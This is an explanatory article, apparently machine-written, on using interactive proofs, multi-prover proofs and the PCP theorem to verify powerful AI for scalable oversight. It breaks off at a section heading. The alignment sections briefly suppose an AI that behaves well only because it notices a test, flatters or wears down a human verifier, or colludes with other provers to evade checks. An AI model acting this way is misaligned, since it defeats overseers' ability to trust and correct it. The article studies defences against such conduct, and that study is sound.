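# Can computational complexity theory contribute to AI alignment? Interactive proofs, multi-prover proofs and probabilistically checkable proofs as tools for verifying powerful AI

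## The question and the terms it needs

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources, chiefly time and memory, that a computer needs to solve them. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want, including systems that outperform the people in charge of them. A group of theorems about proof connects the two fields. Around 1990, complexity theorists showed that a party with little computing power can check the claims of a party with vastly more, even when the stronger party is trying to deceive it.

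In 2022 OpenAI's alignment team asked Scott Aaronson whether three theorems from complexity theory could show how to verify the behaviour of a powerful AI. IP = PSPACE concerns a verifier who questions one prover. MIP = NEXP concerns a verifier who questions several provers that cannot talk to each other. The PCP theorem concerns written proofs that a verifier can check by reading a few symbols at random. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had spent most of his career on the capabilities and limits of quantum computers. In *OpenAI!*, the June 2022 blog post announcing his leave to work at OpenAI, he wrote that the AI safety researchers he met were keener on complexity theory than he was. His answer to their question was "maybe, on some level", with more work to do. He gave most of the credit for their enthusiasm to Paul Christiano, once his undergraduate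 student at MIT, who had helped to start OpenAI's safety group.

The leave lasted two years, and its best-known product was a method for watermarking text written by language models. Aaronson then set up a group in Austin, on a three-year grant from the funder Coefficient Giving, to look for uses of theoretical computer science in alignment. In December 2025 he returned to the 2022 question in *Theory and AI Alignment*, the write-up of a talk, asking how a weak but trustworthy verifier, perhaps a human or a primitive AI, could "force a powerful but untrustworthy super-AI ...". He still hoped the question would lead to something exciting, though he noted that the theorems require the claim being tested to be stated mathematically.

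### Four classes of problem

Complexity theorists measure running time against the length of the input, n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Theorists usually treat such algorithms as feasible. For an input of length 100, n³ is a million steps, which a machine doing a billion steps a second finishes in a millisecond. An algorithm that needs 2ⁿ steps would take the same machine about 40 trillion years.

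P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. One example is whether a chain of friends links two people on Facebook. A program can start from one of them and visit their friends, then friends of friends, and it never needs to visit anyone twice.

NP is the class of problems whose yes answers have a short certificate, meaning a piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Suppose an employer wants 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. There are far too many groups of 300 to try them all. But if somebody hands over a list of 300 names, checking it means looking up 44,850 pairs, which a computer can do quickly. (Strictly, the problem shows the full difficulty of NP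 only if the size of the group is part of the input and grows with the network.) A list of names can't, however, prove that no such group exists.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game such as Reversi on an n-by-n board, where every move fills a square. A program can play through every possible game, which takes exponential time, but it only needs to remember the line of play it is exploring, at most n² moves. A short certificate that the first player can win is hard to give, because a winning strategy has to include a reply to everything the opponent might do and can be exponentially long when written out in full.

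NEXP is like NP, except that the certificate may be exponentially long and the check may take exponential time. One example is the problem of deciding whether square tiles with coloured edges, chosen from a given catalogue, can cover a floor 2ⁿ tiles long and 2ⁿ wide so that touching edges always match. The certificate is a layout of the floor. The catalogue fits on a page, but when n is 40 the layout lists about 10²⁴ tiles, which is too many to read.

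Each class includes the one before it:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ NEXP

A checker that can solve a problem alone needs no certificate, so P is contained in NP. A machine with polynomial memory can try every possible certificate in turn, reusing the same memory each time, so NP is contained in PSPACE. Such a machine has only exponentially many possible states, and it would loop forever if it repeated one, so it must finish within exponential time. PSPACE is therefore contained in NEXP. Theorists have known since the 1970s that NP is strictly smaller than NEXP, so PSPACE must be strictly larger than NP, strictly smaller than NEXP, or both.

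Whether P equals NP was still an open question in December 2026. Fortnow believes that they differ and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the nearest result to such a proof, which came only days before Fortnow wrote. Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day. This is an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that theorists had long regarded as a warm-up for it. The theorems that interested OpenAI's team, IP = PSPACE, MIP = NEXP and the PCP theorem, hold whether or not P equals NP.

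### Interactive proofs

An ordinary mathematical proof is a text that one party writes and another reads. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and independently László Babai, introduced interactive proofs, which replace the text with a conversation between a prover and a verifier. The verifier runs in polynomial time and may toss coins. The prover has unlimited computing power, and the verifier has no reason to trust it. Both see the same claim and exchange at most polynomially many messages, after which the verifier accepts or rejects. The protocol specifies what the verifier does at each step and how an honest prover behaves, but a dishonest prover can use any strategy.

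Two conditions make such a conversation a proof:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, there is a prover strategy that makes the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, then for *every* prover strategy the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/3.

The fractions are a convention, because repetition can push them arbitrarily close to 1 and 0. If the verifier runs the protocol many times with fresh random coins and takes the majority verdict, the chance of error shrinks exponentially with the number of runs. In many protocols the honest prover never fails, so the verifier can require every run to succeed. If a cheating prover passes one run with probability at most 1/2, it passes all k runs with probability at most 1/2ᵏ.

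Soundness only limits the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim. If the verifier rejects, the claim may be false, or it may be true and the prover may have chosen not to prove it. To determine whether a claim is true or false, the verifier needs one protocol for proving the claim, another for proving its negation, and a prover willing to take part.

### An example: telling two graphs apart

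In 1986, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a protocol that shows how an interactive proof works in three steps. It concerns whether two graphs are isomorphic. A graph is a set of dots with lines between some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabeling the dots of one turns it into the other. For example, two charts of who knows whom, with the names removed, are isomorphic if they could be charts of the same group.

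Showing that two graphs *are* isomorphic is easy for anyone who knows the relabelling, since it serves as a certificate. Showing that they are not is another matter. With only 20 dots there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ relabellings to rule out, and there is no equally obvious thing to hand over. (Clever programs deal with most graphs of practical interest quickly, and Babai found a much faster general algorithm in 2015. The problem earns its place here by its simplicity.)

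So let the prover claim that graphs A and B are *not* isomorphic. Each round goes as follows.

1. The verifier tosses a coin in secret to choose A or B, shuffles the labels of the chosen graph at random, and sends the prover the result.
2. The prover replies "A" or "B".
3. The verifier checks the reply against the coin.

If the claim is true, the shuffled graph is isomorphic to exactly one of the two originals, and a prover with unlimited computing power can find out which by trying every relabelling. The prover answers correctly every time, so the protocol has perfect completeness.

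If the claim is false, A and B are the same graph under different labels, so a random shuffle of A is as likely to produce any given labelled graph as a random shuffle of B. The graph the prover receives therefore carries no information about the coin flip, and however clever the prover is, it guesses right half the time. A prover making a false claim passes 20 rounds with probability 1/2²⁰, or one in 1,048,576.

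A blind tasting works the same way. Someone who says two colas taste different can prove it to a person who can't taste the difference, if that person pours the glasses out of sight. The verifier doesn't have to solve the problem, because it chooses each answer first and builds the question from it.

If the verifier tosses no coins, the prover can predict every question and write out the whole conversation in advance. The verifier can check that text in polynomial time, so the text is an NP certificate. Interaction without randomness therefore gives exactly NP. Most theorists expect randomness without interaction, where the prover sends a single message before the verifier tosses its coins, to be no stronger than NP. In the graph protocol, for example, the reply "A" means nothing without the question it answers. With both interaction and randomness, the verifier can check any claim in PSPACE,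 as IP = PSPACE establishes.

This protocol also needs the coin to stay secret, since a prover who sees it can always reply correctly. But Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed in 1986 how to convert any interactive proof into one where the verifier tosses its coins in the open, as long as the prover sends each message before seeing the next toss.

### What alignment researchers see in it

Soundness is attractive for alignment because it holds for every prover strategy, regardless of what the prover wants, how it works inside or how intelligent it is. Most alignment research cannot offer such a guarantee. Aaronson describes the field's recent progress as almost entirely empirical, a matter of trying things and seeing what works, and the fear is that such methods will stop working against a superintelligence. An AI that behaves well in tests may do so because it has good aims or because it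 has noticed the test. A sound protocol does not have to distinguish these cases, because the same bound on false acceptances applies to both.

In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Aaronson imagined a superintelligent alien landing on Earth. Nobody would be surprised if it beat everyone at chess. More surprisingly, it could also *prove* to us who wins at chess with perfect play, in a short conversation that requires only small computations on our side, and we could believe the result without trusting the alien. Aaronson said OpenAI had argued to him that it would be wonderful to do the same with a human as the verifier and an AI as the prover.

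Soundness does assume that the verifier's coins are truly random, that the verifier follows the protocol exactly, and that the prover can affect it only through the messages. A person whom the prover can flatter, bore or wear down may not meet these conditions. We also can't infer anything about the prover's character from an accepted proof. For example, a prover whose twenty correct replies show that two graphs differ may still be hostile.

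These proof systems are meant to help with the alignment problem called *scalable oversight*. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines it as the problem of correctly rewarding the behaviour we intend from AI systems when humans cannot efficiently judge that behaviour. More loosely, the term covers any method by which a weaker overseer supervises a stronger system. The hope of doing this depends on checking work being easier than producing it. Aaronson noted in 2022 that the gap in difficulty can be enormous if P ≠ NP, but is typically much smaller in machine learning, where a model may recognise a cat picture more easily than it can produce one. He wondered how far interactive protocols, or debates between competing AIs, could widen the gap.

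Not everyone expects this to be enough. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a public exchange on scalable oversight in August 2026 between Eliezer Yudkowsky, long known for his pessimism about AI, and Geoffrey Irving, who led the original work on debate. Yudkowsky said he expected that current human institutions would be unable to align superintelligent systems, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

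A verifier could do two jobs for an AI developer, each with different requirements. The first, which matches AISI's definition, is to supply the reward signal in training. An overseer scores the model's answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the overseer cannot tell a correct answer from a persuasive one, training rewards persuasion. If a sound and complete protocol replaces the overseer's impression, a false claim rarely earns the reward, and an honest case for a true claim nearly always does. Completeness matters as much as soundness here, because training won't reinforce honest work that earns no reward. The guarantee also has to cover every prover, not just typical ones, because training searches through possible provers and will tend to find any that the verifier wrongly accepts. The check must also be efficient, because training requires a great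 many verdicts.

The other job is to check outputs once the model is in use. A software patch or a medical diagnosis goes ahead only if the verifier accepts the argument for it. A single false acceptance can now cause harm, so the number of rounds should depend on the stakes and the number of claims to be checked. With 20 rounds of a protocol like the one for graphs, a prover that makes a million false claims will get about one accepted on average. With 40 rounds, the chance for each claim drops to about one in a trillion. Rejection during training lowers the model's reward, but rejection in use leaves people without an answer they wanted, and they will be tempted to let the model try again. Every retry gives a dishonest prover another chance to have a false claim accepted, so the error bound has to cover retries too.

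## One untrusted prover: how IP = PSPACE works

The protocol for telling two graphs apart works because a verifier can shuffle a graph's labels without being able to solve the problem itself. Most problems have no comparable operation. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992) recall in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* that theorists generally expected interactive proofs to cover little more than NP, and doubted in particular that a prover could ever convince a verifier that a logical formula has no solution.

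Researchers overturned that belief within a month, according to the chronology in *IP = PSPACE* (Mittmann, 2006). On 27 November 1989, Noam Nisan emailed a few colleagues a protocol that used several provers for the permanent, a quantity that can count the ways to pair off N boys with N girls they know. By 13 December, he, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow and Howard Karloff had a version with a single prover. On 26 December, Adi Shamir extended their technique to every problem in PSPACE.

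Babai, Fortnow and Shamir soon found that the technique used for the permanent can also count the solutions of a logical formula, which is an easier example to follow.

### Turning logic into algebra

Each variable in the formula (x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT x₃ is either 1 (true) or 0 (false). Three of the eight possible assignments make the formula true, because x₃ has to be 0 and x₁ and x₂ can't both be 0. A verifier can check this count by trying all eight. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ assignments, which is too many to try, and a small random sample would almost certainly miss a lone solution.

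*Arithmetisation* gets around this by rewriting the formula as a polynomial. The rules are:

- NOT y becomes 1 − y.
- y AND z becomes yz.
- y OR z becomes y + z − yz.

For inputs of 0 and 1, each expression on the right gives the same answer as the logic on the left. The example becomes

g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)(1 − x₃)

and the number of solutions is the sum of g over all eight assignments.

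g is useful because it also has values where the formula has none. For example, x₁ = 5 has no meaning in logic, but g(5, 20, 7) is (25 − 100)(1 − 7) = 450. To keep numbers from growing, the verifier works in a finite field, here the whole numbers from 0 to 100 with arithmetic that wraps around at 101, so 450 becomes 46. Because 101 is prime, the verifier can divide by anything except 0, and the usual facts about polynomials still hold.

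The verifier can compute g at any such point in about as many steps as the formula has symbols. It needs the formula itself to do this, so the method fails if part of the computation is a black box, such as a person's judgment.

### Why one random point is enough

A straight line that isn't flat crosses zero once, and a parabola at most twice. In general, a polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d zeros, unless it is zero everywhere. Two different polynomials of degree at most d therefore agree at no more than d points, because their difference is zero wherever they agree and also has degree at most d. In a field of at least a million elements, two different polynomials of degree 10 agree at a random point with probability at most 1 in 100,000.

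The *Schwartz-Zippel lemma* extends this to several variables. Two different polynomials of total degree at most d over a finite field F agree at a random point with probability at most d/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in F.

Arithmetisation can turn a difference at a single assignment into a difference at most points. For example, the formula "x₁ AND x₂ AND … AND x₂₀" differs from an always-false formula on only one of 1,048,576 assignments, so a random assignment would almost never tell them apart. Their polynomials are x₁x₂…x₂₀ and 0. Over the field of 101 elements, these differ wherever none of the twenty coordinates is 0, which is about 82% of all points.

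### The sum-check protocol

The verifier still can't add up 2ⁿ values of g, but the *sum-check protocol* lets it confirm the total while evaluating g only once. Suppose the prover claims that the total is C.

1. The prover sends a polynomial s(X) in one variable. An honest prover computes it by leaving x₁ as the unknown X and adding up g over all 0/1 values of the other variables.
2. The verifier checks that s has the permitted degree and that s(0) + s(1) = C, since x₁ is either 0 or 1 in the original sum.
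3. The verifier picks a random field element r and sends it to the prover. The claim is now that the sum over the remaining variables, with x₁ fixed at r, equals s(r).
4. They repeat this for x₂, x₃ and so on. After the last variable there is nothing left to add up, and the verifier computes g at the random point itself.

In the example, the honest first message is X + 1. Its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 2, which add up to the true count of 3. A prover that claims 4 can't send X + 1, because the check would fail at once. It needs some other line whose two values add up to 4, such as 2X + 1. That line meets the honest one only at X = 0, so 100 of the 101 possible challenges leave the prover with another false claim to defend. Here is how the rest might go, with challenges of 5, 20 and 7:

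| Round | Honest message | Cheating message | Challenge | Honest claim carried forward | Cheating claim carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X + 1 | 2X + 1 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 2 | 5 − 4X | 5X + 3 | 20 | 26 | 2 |
| 3 | 26 − 26X | 2 − 2X | 7 | 46 | 89 |

Every message in the table passes the check for its round. In round 2, for example, the cheating prover needs a polynomial whose values at X = 0 and X = 1 sum to 11, and 5X + 3 gives 3 + 8. But at the end the verifier computes g(5, 20, 7) = 46 for itself and rejects the claim of 89.

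A cheating prover can choose where its false line meets the true one (at X = 90 in round 2), but it can't choose the challenge and must send its message first. If it knew that the first challenge would be 0, it could safely send 2X + 1, since both lines equal 1 there, and answer honestly from then on. The protection therefore depends entirely on the prover being unable to predict each challenge, which doesn't need to stay secret once the prover has committed to a message.

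The same reasoning gives the general error bound. If the current claim is false, the prover has to send a polynomial other than the honest one, and the two agree at no more than d points, where d is the highest degree of any variable in g. The prover escapes in a given round with probability at most d/|F|. Over n rounds, one per variable, it escapes with probability at most

nd / |F|

which is the number of rounds times the degree, divided by the size of the field. In the example that is 3/101, or about 3%.

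The verifier can shrink this error by using a bigger field, which it needs anyway to check an exact count. In a field of 101 elements, counts of 3 and 104 look the same, so the prime should exceed the largest possible count, 2ⁿ. With 100 variables and degree at most 50, a prime just above 2¹⁰⁰ has 31 digits and brings the error below 1 in 10²⁶.

A count of zero means that the formula has no solution, so a prover can use sum-check to show that a social network has no group of 300 mutual friends, which a list of names couldn't show. The prover and verifier write "these 300 people are all friends" as a formula, and the prover shows that no choice of 300 people satisfies it.

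### From counting to PSPACE

Counting covers many problems, but to reach all of PSPACE the prover has to handle *quantified formulas*, which put "for all" (∀) or "there exists" (∃) in front of each variable. A formula that begins ∃x₁∀x₂∃x₃ can be read as the claim that the first player in a game has a move such that, whatever the opponent replies, the first player has a next move, and so on until the first player wins.

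Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer showed in 1973 that every PSPACE problem can take this form. A machine gets from state A to state B in at most 2ᵏ steps exactly when there exists a halfway state Z such that it gets from A to Z, and from Z to B, in at most 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps each. Writing out both halves would double the formula at every level, so the formula stays short by using a ∀ that ranges over the two halves and needs only one copy.

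The rules for AND and OR turn quantifiers into algebra. "For all x, P(x)" means P(0) AND P(1), so it becomes the product P(0)·P(1). "There exists x with P(x)" means P(0) OR P(1), so it becomes 1 − (1 − P(0))(1 − P(1)). The whole formula then equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The protocol removes one quantifier per round, much as sum-check does, except that for a ∀ the verifier checks s(0)·s(1) instead of s(0) + s(1).

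Unfortunately, each quantifier can double the degrees of all the other variables, because both factors in the product P(0)·P(1) contain them. *Notes on Complexity Theory* (Katz, 2011) gives the possible degree as 2ⁿ·3m for a formula with n variables and m clauses of three terms each. With 50 variables and 200 clauses, that is nearly 10¹⁸. Even an honest prover couldn't convince the verifier, because its first message would be too long for the verifier to read.

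Shamir's solution was to rewrite the formula before turning it into algebra. He used plain addition for OR and ∃, so that "true" means any non-zero value and only a ∀ can double a degree. Then he arranged for at most one ∀ to stand between a variable's quantifier and any place where the variable appears. A worksheet on the proof, SLMath's *IP for PSPACE* (2023), has an example that breaks this rule:

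∃x₁ ∀x₂ [(x₁ OR x₂) AND ∀x₃ (x₁ OR x₃)]

The last x₁ sits behind both ∀x₂ and ∀x₃. The remedy is to introduce a copy of x₁, here called y, after the first ∀ and to require that the copy match the original:

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃y [(y = x₁) AND (y OR x₂) AND ∀x₃ (y OR x₃)]

Now x₁ crosses only ∀x₂, and y crosses only ∀x₃, so the degree in each variable can double at most once. Mittmann shows that this degree stays below twice the length of the rewritten formula, and that the rewriting takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the original formula's length.

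Using addition for OR can make values enormous. A trivially true formula with k variables can have the value 2 to the power 2ᵏ⁻¹, which is too long to write down for k = 100. The prover therefore begins by choosing a prime that doesn't divide the value, and both sides work with remainders modulo that prime. A dishonest prover gains nothing from this choice, because a false formula has the value 0, which leaves remainder 0 for every prime.

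Alexander Shen later found a tidier way to control the degree, which Katz uses. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, replacing x⁵ with x changes nothing at 0 and 1, the only points that matter for logic. Shen inserted such a reduction for each variable after each quantifier, and made the prover justify each reduction in a separate round. The prover sends the polynomial s as it was before the reduction. The verifier draws the straight line through s(0) and s(1), checks that the line passes through the value it already holds, and picks a new random point on s. The reductions add roughly n²/2 rounds, but the messages stay short. The total error is at most (3mn + n²)/|F|. For 100 variables and 500 clauses, that means 5,150 rounds and an error of at most 160,000/|F|, which is negligible if the field has 2¹²⁸ elements.

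So interactive proofs cover everything in PSPACE. They cover nothing beyond it, which is easier to show. All the conversations the two parties could have form a tree. A machine can work through the tree branch by branch, taking the best option wherever the prover speaks and the average wherever the verifier tosses coins. At the root it finds the highest probability with which any prover could succeed. As with Reversi, the machine only has to remember the branch it is on, so polynomial memory is enough. A prover therefore gains nothing here from having more power than PSPACE.

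### What it costs to be honest

The verifier does a modest amount of work, but the prover does vastly more. In sum-check with 100 variables, the honest prover's first message requires adding up 2⁹⁹ terms for each value of X. At a billion terms a second, each sum takes 20 trillion years. Cleverer methods may be faster for particular formulas, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method that works for all of them. Thaler (2017), in *The GKR Protocol and Its Efficient Implementation*, says that no real-world entity can act as the prover for large, hard instances of these problems.

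Knowing the answer isn't enough either. An AI might see, by some insight, that a formula has no solution. The verifier will still ask about partial sums at points like x₁ = 5, where the insight may be silent. (If the insight amounts to a short conventional proof, the AI can hand that over and skip the protocol.)

The amount of computation the prover needs doesn't affect soundness, but it undermines completeness, which here assumes a prover with unlimited computing power. An AI developer doesn't have such a prover, so training with this protocol would fail to reward honest models for true claims that they lacked the computing power to prove.

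For a long time, the honest prover took more than polynomial time even on easier problems, such as those solved by programs that need hardly any memory. Turning an ordinary program with running time T and memory s into a quantified formula gives about s·log T variables, and the prover's work is exponential in that number.

### Proofs that an ordinary computer can give

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum solved this for a large class of computations in *Delegating Computation: Interactive Proofs for Muggles* (2017), the full version of a 2008 paper. In their protocol, the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier does little more than read the input. Theorists call such proofs *doubly-efficient*. The protocol is sound even against cheating provers with unlimited computing power, and its soundness doesn't depend on any unproven assumption.

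A proof can be useful even when the verifier could in principle compute the answer alone, because a phone can't do in practice what a data centre can. Goldwasser and colleagues had in mind weak devices that hand work to stronger ones, and projects such as SETI@home, which split a huge computation among volunteers' computers. A volunteer could report that some radio data contains no signs of extraterrestrial intelligence without having analysed it. The project needs to catch this without redoing the work.

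The protocol treats the computation as a circuit made of layers of gates. Each gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer below. For example, a circuit might square four numbers, add the squares in pairs, and then add the two results. For the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, the squares are 1, 4, 9 and 16, the pair sums are 5 and 25, and the output is 30.

Earlier protocols turned the whole computation into one algebraic expression. This one works through it a layer at a time, from the output down to the input. Each layer has a polynomial W that equals each gate's value at that gate's label, written in 0s and 1s. The pair sums, 5 and 25, have labels 0 and 1, so W(X) = 5 + 20X. If the prover claims an output of 30, it sends this line, and the verifier checks that 5 + 25 = 30. A prover that claims 31 has to send a different line to pass the check, such as 6 + 19X. The verifier then picks a random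 point, say 3, where the true line gives 65 and the false one gives 63. The prover now has to defend the false claim that W(3) = 63, and then a false claim about the squares.

In a general circuit, the polynomial for layer i depends on the layer below it, numbered i + 1, as follows:

Wᵢ(z) = Σ over b, c of [ addᵢ(z,b,c)·(Wᵢ₊₁(b) + Wᵢ₊₁(c)) + multᵢ(z,b,c)·Wᵢ₊₁(b)·Wᵢ₊₁(c) ]

Here b and c run over the labels of the gates in the lower layer. The function addᵢ(z,b,c) is 1 if gate z adds the values of gates b and c, and 0 otherwise, and multᵢ does the same for multiplication. Both extend to the rest of the field as polynomials. The protocol then runs like this:

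1. The prover states the output, which gives the verifier a claim about the top layer's polynomial at one random point.
2. The two parties run sum-check on the formula above. This leaves the verifier needing the lower layer's polynomial at two random points, and the prover supplies both values.
3. To avoid having twice as many claims at each layer, they merge the two. The prover sends the polynomial's values along the straight line through both points, as a polynomial in one variable. The verifier checks the two ends and picks a random point on the line, which leaves one claim. Lund and colleagues had used the same trick for the permanent.
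4. They repeat this for each layer until the claim concerns the input. The verifier has the input and checks the claim directly.

If the stated output is wrong, then with high probability the claim at every later layer is also wrong, and the last claim contradicts data the verifier has.

For a circuit with S gates in d layers and an input of length n, the prover takes time polynomial in S. The verifier takes time close to n, multiplied by a factor that grows with d but only logarithmically with S. For a circuit with a thousand layers of a billion gates each, Thaler's accounting gives about 60 rounds per layer with three field elements per round, plus about 30 more elements per layer for the merging step. The prover therefore sends roughly 200,000 field elements to prove the output of a trillion-gate circuit. Graham Cormode, Michael Mitzenmacher and Thaler later reduced the prover's time to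 about S·log S, not much more than running the circuit, and produced the first working implementation.

The verifier's savings depend on the circuit's depth and wiring. Its work grows with the number of layers, so the method suits computations that many processors can do in parallel, such as multiplying matrices or searching for patterns. If each step has to wait for the one before, the circuit is nearly as deep as it is large, and the verifier saves little. The wiring also has to have a short description, because the verifier has no time to look at every gate. For an irregular circuit, the verifier can study the wiring before the input arrives, but this takes about as long as running the circuit, and the verifier can safely use the results only once.

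Tens of thousands of rounds are also inconvenient over a network. A conversion by Yael Kalai and Ran Raz compresses such a protocol into one question and one answer, but soundness then rests on a cryptographic assumption and holds only against provers with limited computing power. That is reasonable when the prover is a cloud provider. A powerful AI, however, may be much better at breaking ciphers than the people who chose the assumption, and interactive proofs are attractive partly because they are sound even against provers with unlimited computing power.

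### What an overseer would gain

Suppose an AI designs a chemical plant controller with 200 bits of memory and claims that no sequence of sensor readings can put it into any of a list of forbidden states. The controller has about 10⁶⁰ possible states, too many to test. Deciding whether such claims are true is a problem in PSPACE, so if the AI could carry out the honest prover's part, an engineer with a laptop could determine whether this one is true by questioning the AI, with an error rate chosen beforehand. The engineer wouldn't need to understand the design or trust the AI.

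That "if" is demanding, because honest proving can require so much computation from the AI. Doubly-efficient proofs require much less, but they can verify less. They would let an overseer confirm that an AI ran a given simulation, or searched all of a large set of records, and reported the result correctly. An honest AI has enough computing power to produce these proofs, so they could be used in training as well as for checking outputs in deployment. Researchers have begun to train models to produce interactive proofs.

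Aaronson's caveat that someone must first state the claim in mathematics applies in both cases. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) take IP = PSPACE and doubly-efficient proofs as models for supervising AI, but note that the existing methods cover only precisely defined tasks, such as finding a solution when the code for checking solutions is available. Kalai, a co-author of the 2008 protocol, makes the same point with Chen and Xi in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026). They say that the classical results don't carry over to AI safety, mainly because those results need the computation spelled out, for instance as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

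Even for the controller, the proof covers only what the engineer wrote down. If the list of forbidden states leaves out a dangerous one, an honest AI can prove the claim and the verifier can correctly accept it, but the plant can still blow up.

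## Separated provers and spot-checked proofs: MIP = NEXP and the PCP theorem

A verifier questioning a single prover can check claims about any problem in PSPACE, but none outside it. Adding a second prover extends this to a much larger class, NEXP, as long as the two provers can't communicate.

Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson introduced this arrangement in 1988, mainly for use in cryptography. Both provers have unlimited computing power, and the verifier trusts neither. They may agree on a strategy beforehand, but once questioning starts, each sees only its own conversation with the verifier. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser, in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, compare the provers to two suspects in a bank robbery whom Scotland Yard questions in separate rooms. Separation helps innocent suspects, because matching stories are more convincing when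 neither suspect could hear the other.

### The clause-versus-variable game

Many logical formulas are lists of *clauses*, which are conditions joined by OR, and a solution has to satisfy every clause. Take this list of four:

- x OR y
- x OR NOT y
- NOT x OR y
- NOT x OR NOT y

The formula has no solution, because any choice of values for x and y fails exactly one clause. Suppose a lone prover claims that the formula has a solution. If the verifier picks a clause at random and asks for the values of x and y, the prover can always give values that satisfy that clause, and it can give different values next time.

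With two provers, the verifier can play what *Quantum Proofs* (2016) calls the clause-versus-variable game:

1. The verifier picks a random clause and asks the first prover for the values of its variables.
2. It picks one of those variables at random and asks the second prover for its value, without revealing the clause.
3. It accepts if the first prover's values satisfy the clause and the two provers agree on the variable they were both asked about.

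The second prover hears only "x" or "y", so its answers to those two questions form a single assignment, in effect chosen before the game begins. (Tossing coins together beforehand would only let the provers pick that assignment at random.) The assignment fails one of the four clauses, and the verifier picks that clause with probability 1/4. To satisfy it, the first prover has to change at least one value, and the verifier then has at least a 1/2 chance of asking the second prover about a changed value. Cheating provers therefore lose each round with probability at least 1/8, and they survive 100 rounds with probability at most (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about one in 630,000. Honest provers with a solution both read their answers from it and never lose.

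The verifier should play the rounds one after another, because a prover that sees all its questions together can make each answer depend on the others. Fortnow and colleagues once assumed that asking all the questions at once would be just as safe, and had to withdraw two results when this turned out to be false. Ran Raz later proved that the error still shrinks exponentially when the questions are asked together, but more slowly.

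### Committing to something too large to send

The verifier never needs to see the whole assignment, so the assignment can be enormous. In the tiling problem, the layout of a floor 2⁴⁰ tiles on each side is far too long to send, but 80 bits are enough to identify one square. The verifier can ask the first prover which tiles lie on two neighbouring squares, and ask the second about one of those squares. The second prover's answers to all the possible questions make up one complete layout, which nobody has to write down.

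This layout might contain only one pair of edges that don't match, and the floor has about 2 × 10²⁴ pairs of neighbours, so random checks would almost never find it. Babai, Fortnow and Lund, in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, note that replacing "all clauses hold" with "most clauses hold" clearly fails. They solved the problem by having the provers hold an algebraic encoding of the assignment.

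The assignment A gives a 0 or 1 for each label, which is a string of bits. Exactly one *multilinear* polynomial, meaning one with degree at most 1 in each variable, agrees with A on all the labels. If two assignments differ on even one label, their polynomials differ at almost every point of a large enough range. The protocol treats the provers' answers about A as values of A's polynomial and has two phases.

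1. **Testing the encoding.** The verifier picks random lines along which only one coordinate changes, asks for A at several points on each, and checks that the values lie on a straight line. If nearly all such lines pass, A agrees with some multilinear polynomial almost everywhere.
2. **Testing the clauses.** The verifier builds an expression that is zero when a clause holds and positive when it fails. A total of zero over all clauses then means that every clause holds. The prover establishes this total by sum-check, and at the end the verifier needs A at just three points, all random.

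To run this with two provers, the verifier asks the first prover all the questions, including those about A, then asks the second prover one of the questions about A, chosen at random. If there are 1,000 such questions and the first prover answers any of them differently from how the second would, the verifier notices with probability at least 1/1,000. Over 10,000 repetitions, provers who were inconsistent in this way every time would escape detection with probability below 1 in 20,000.

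The resulting theorem is

MIP = NEXP

where MIP is the class of problems with multi-prover interactive proofs. Two provers are enough for all of them. Nothing beyond NEXP is possible, because a machine could guess the provers' complete strategies, which are exponentially long, and then try every outcome of the verifier's coins. Since NEXP is known to be larger than NP, the theorem also settles something that IP = PSPACE leaves open. It shows that some problems that no computer can solve in polynomial time nevertheless have proofs that a verifier can check in polynomial time.

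### What breaks if the provers communicate

If the second prover in the clause-versus-variable game learns which clause the first one received, it can repeat the first prover's values, and the pair can win every round even when the claim is false. Harsha (2021) explains in his lecture notes that a single prover can simulate several, but only if each of them knows the others' questions. Provers that share their questions are therefore equivalent to a single prover, and the verifier can check only claims in PSPACE.

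Provers could also learn something from *when* a question arrives. Babai and colleagues rule this out in their definition, and point out that a protocol can enforce this rule by fixing the time and recipient of every message in advance. The provers can't talk during a round, but they may talk between rounds, because the chance of catching them in a round doesn't depend on what they said before it.

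Provers that share entangled quantum particles can get correlated measurement results, but they cannot use the entanglement to exchange messages. In *MIP\*=RE*, Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020) proved that with such provers a verifier can check every claim that a computer could confirm in finite time, however long, such as that a given program eventually halts. The result also refuted Connes' embedding conjecture, a long-standing problem in operator algebras. *MIPco=coRE* (2025) shows that under a different mathematical model of entanglement, the verifier can instead check every claim that a computer could refute in finite time if it were false, such as that a given program never halts.

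### From two provers to a written proof

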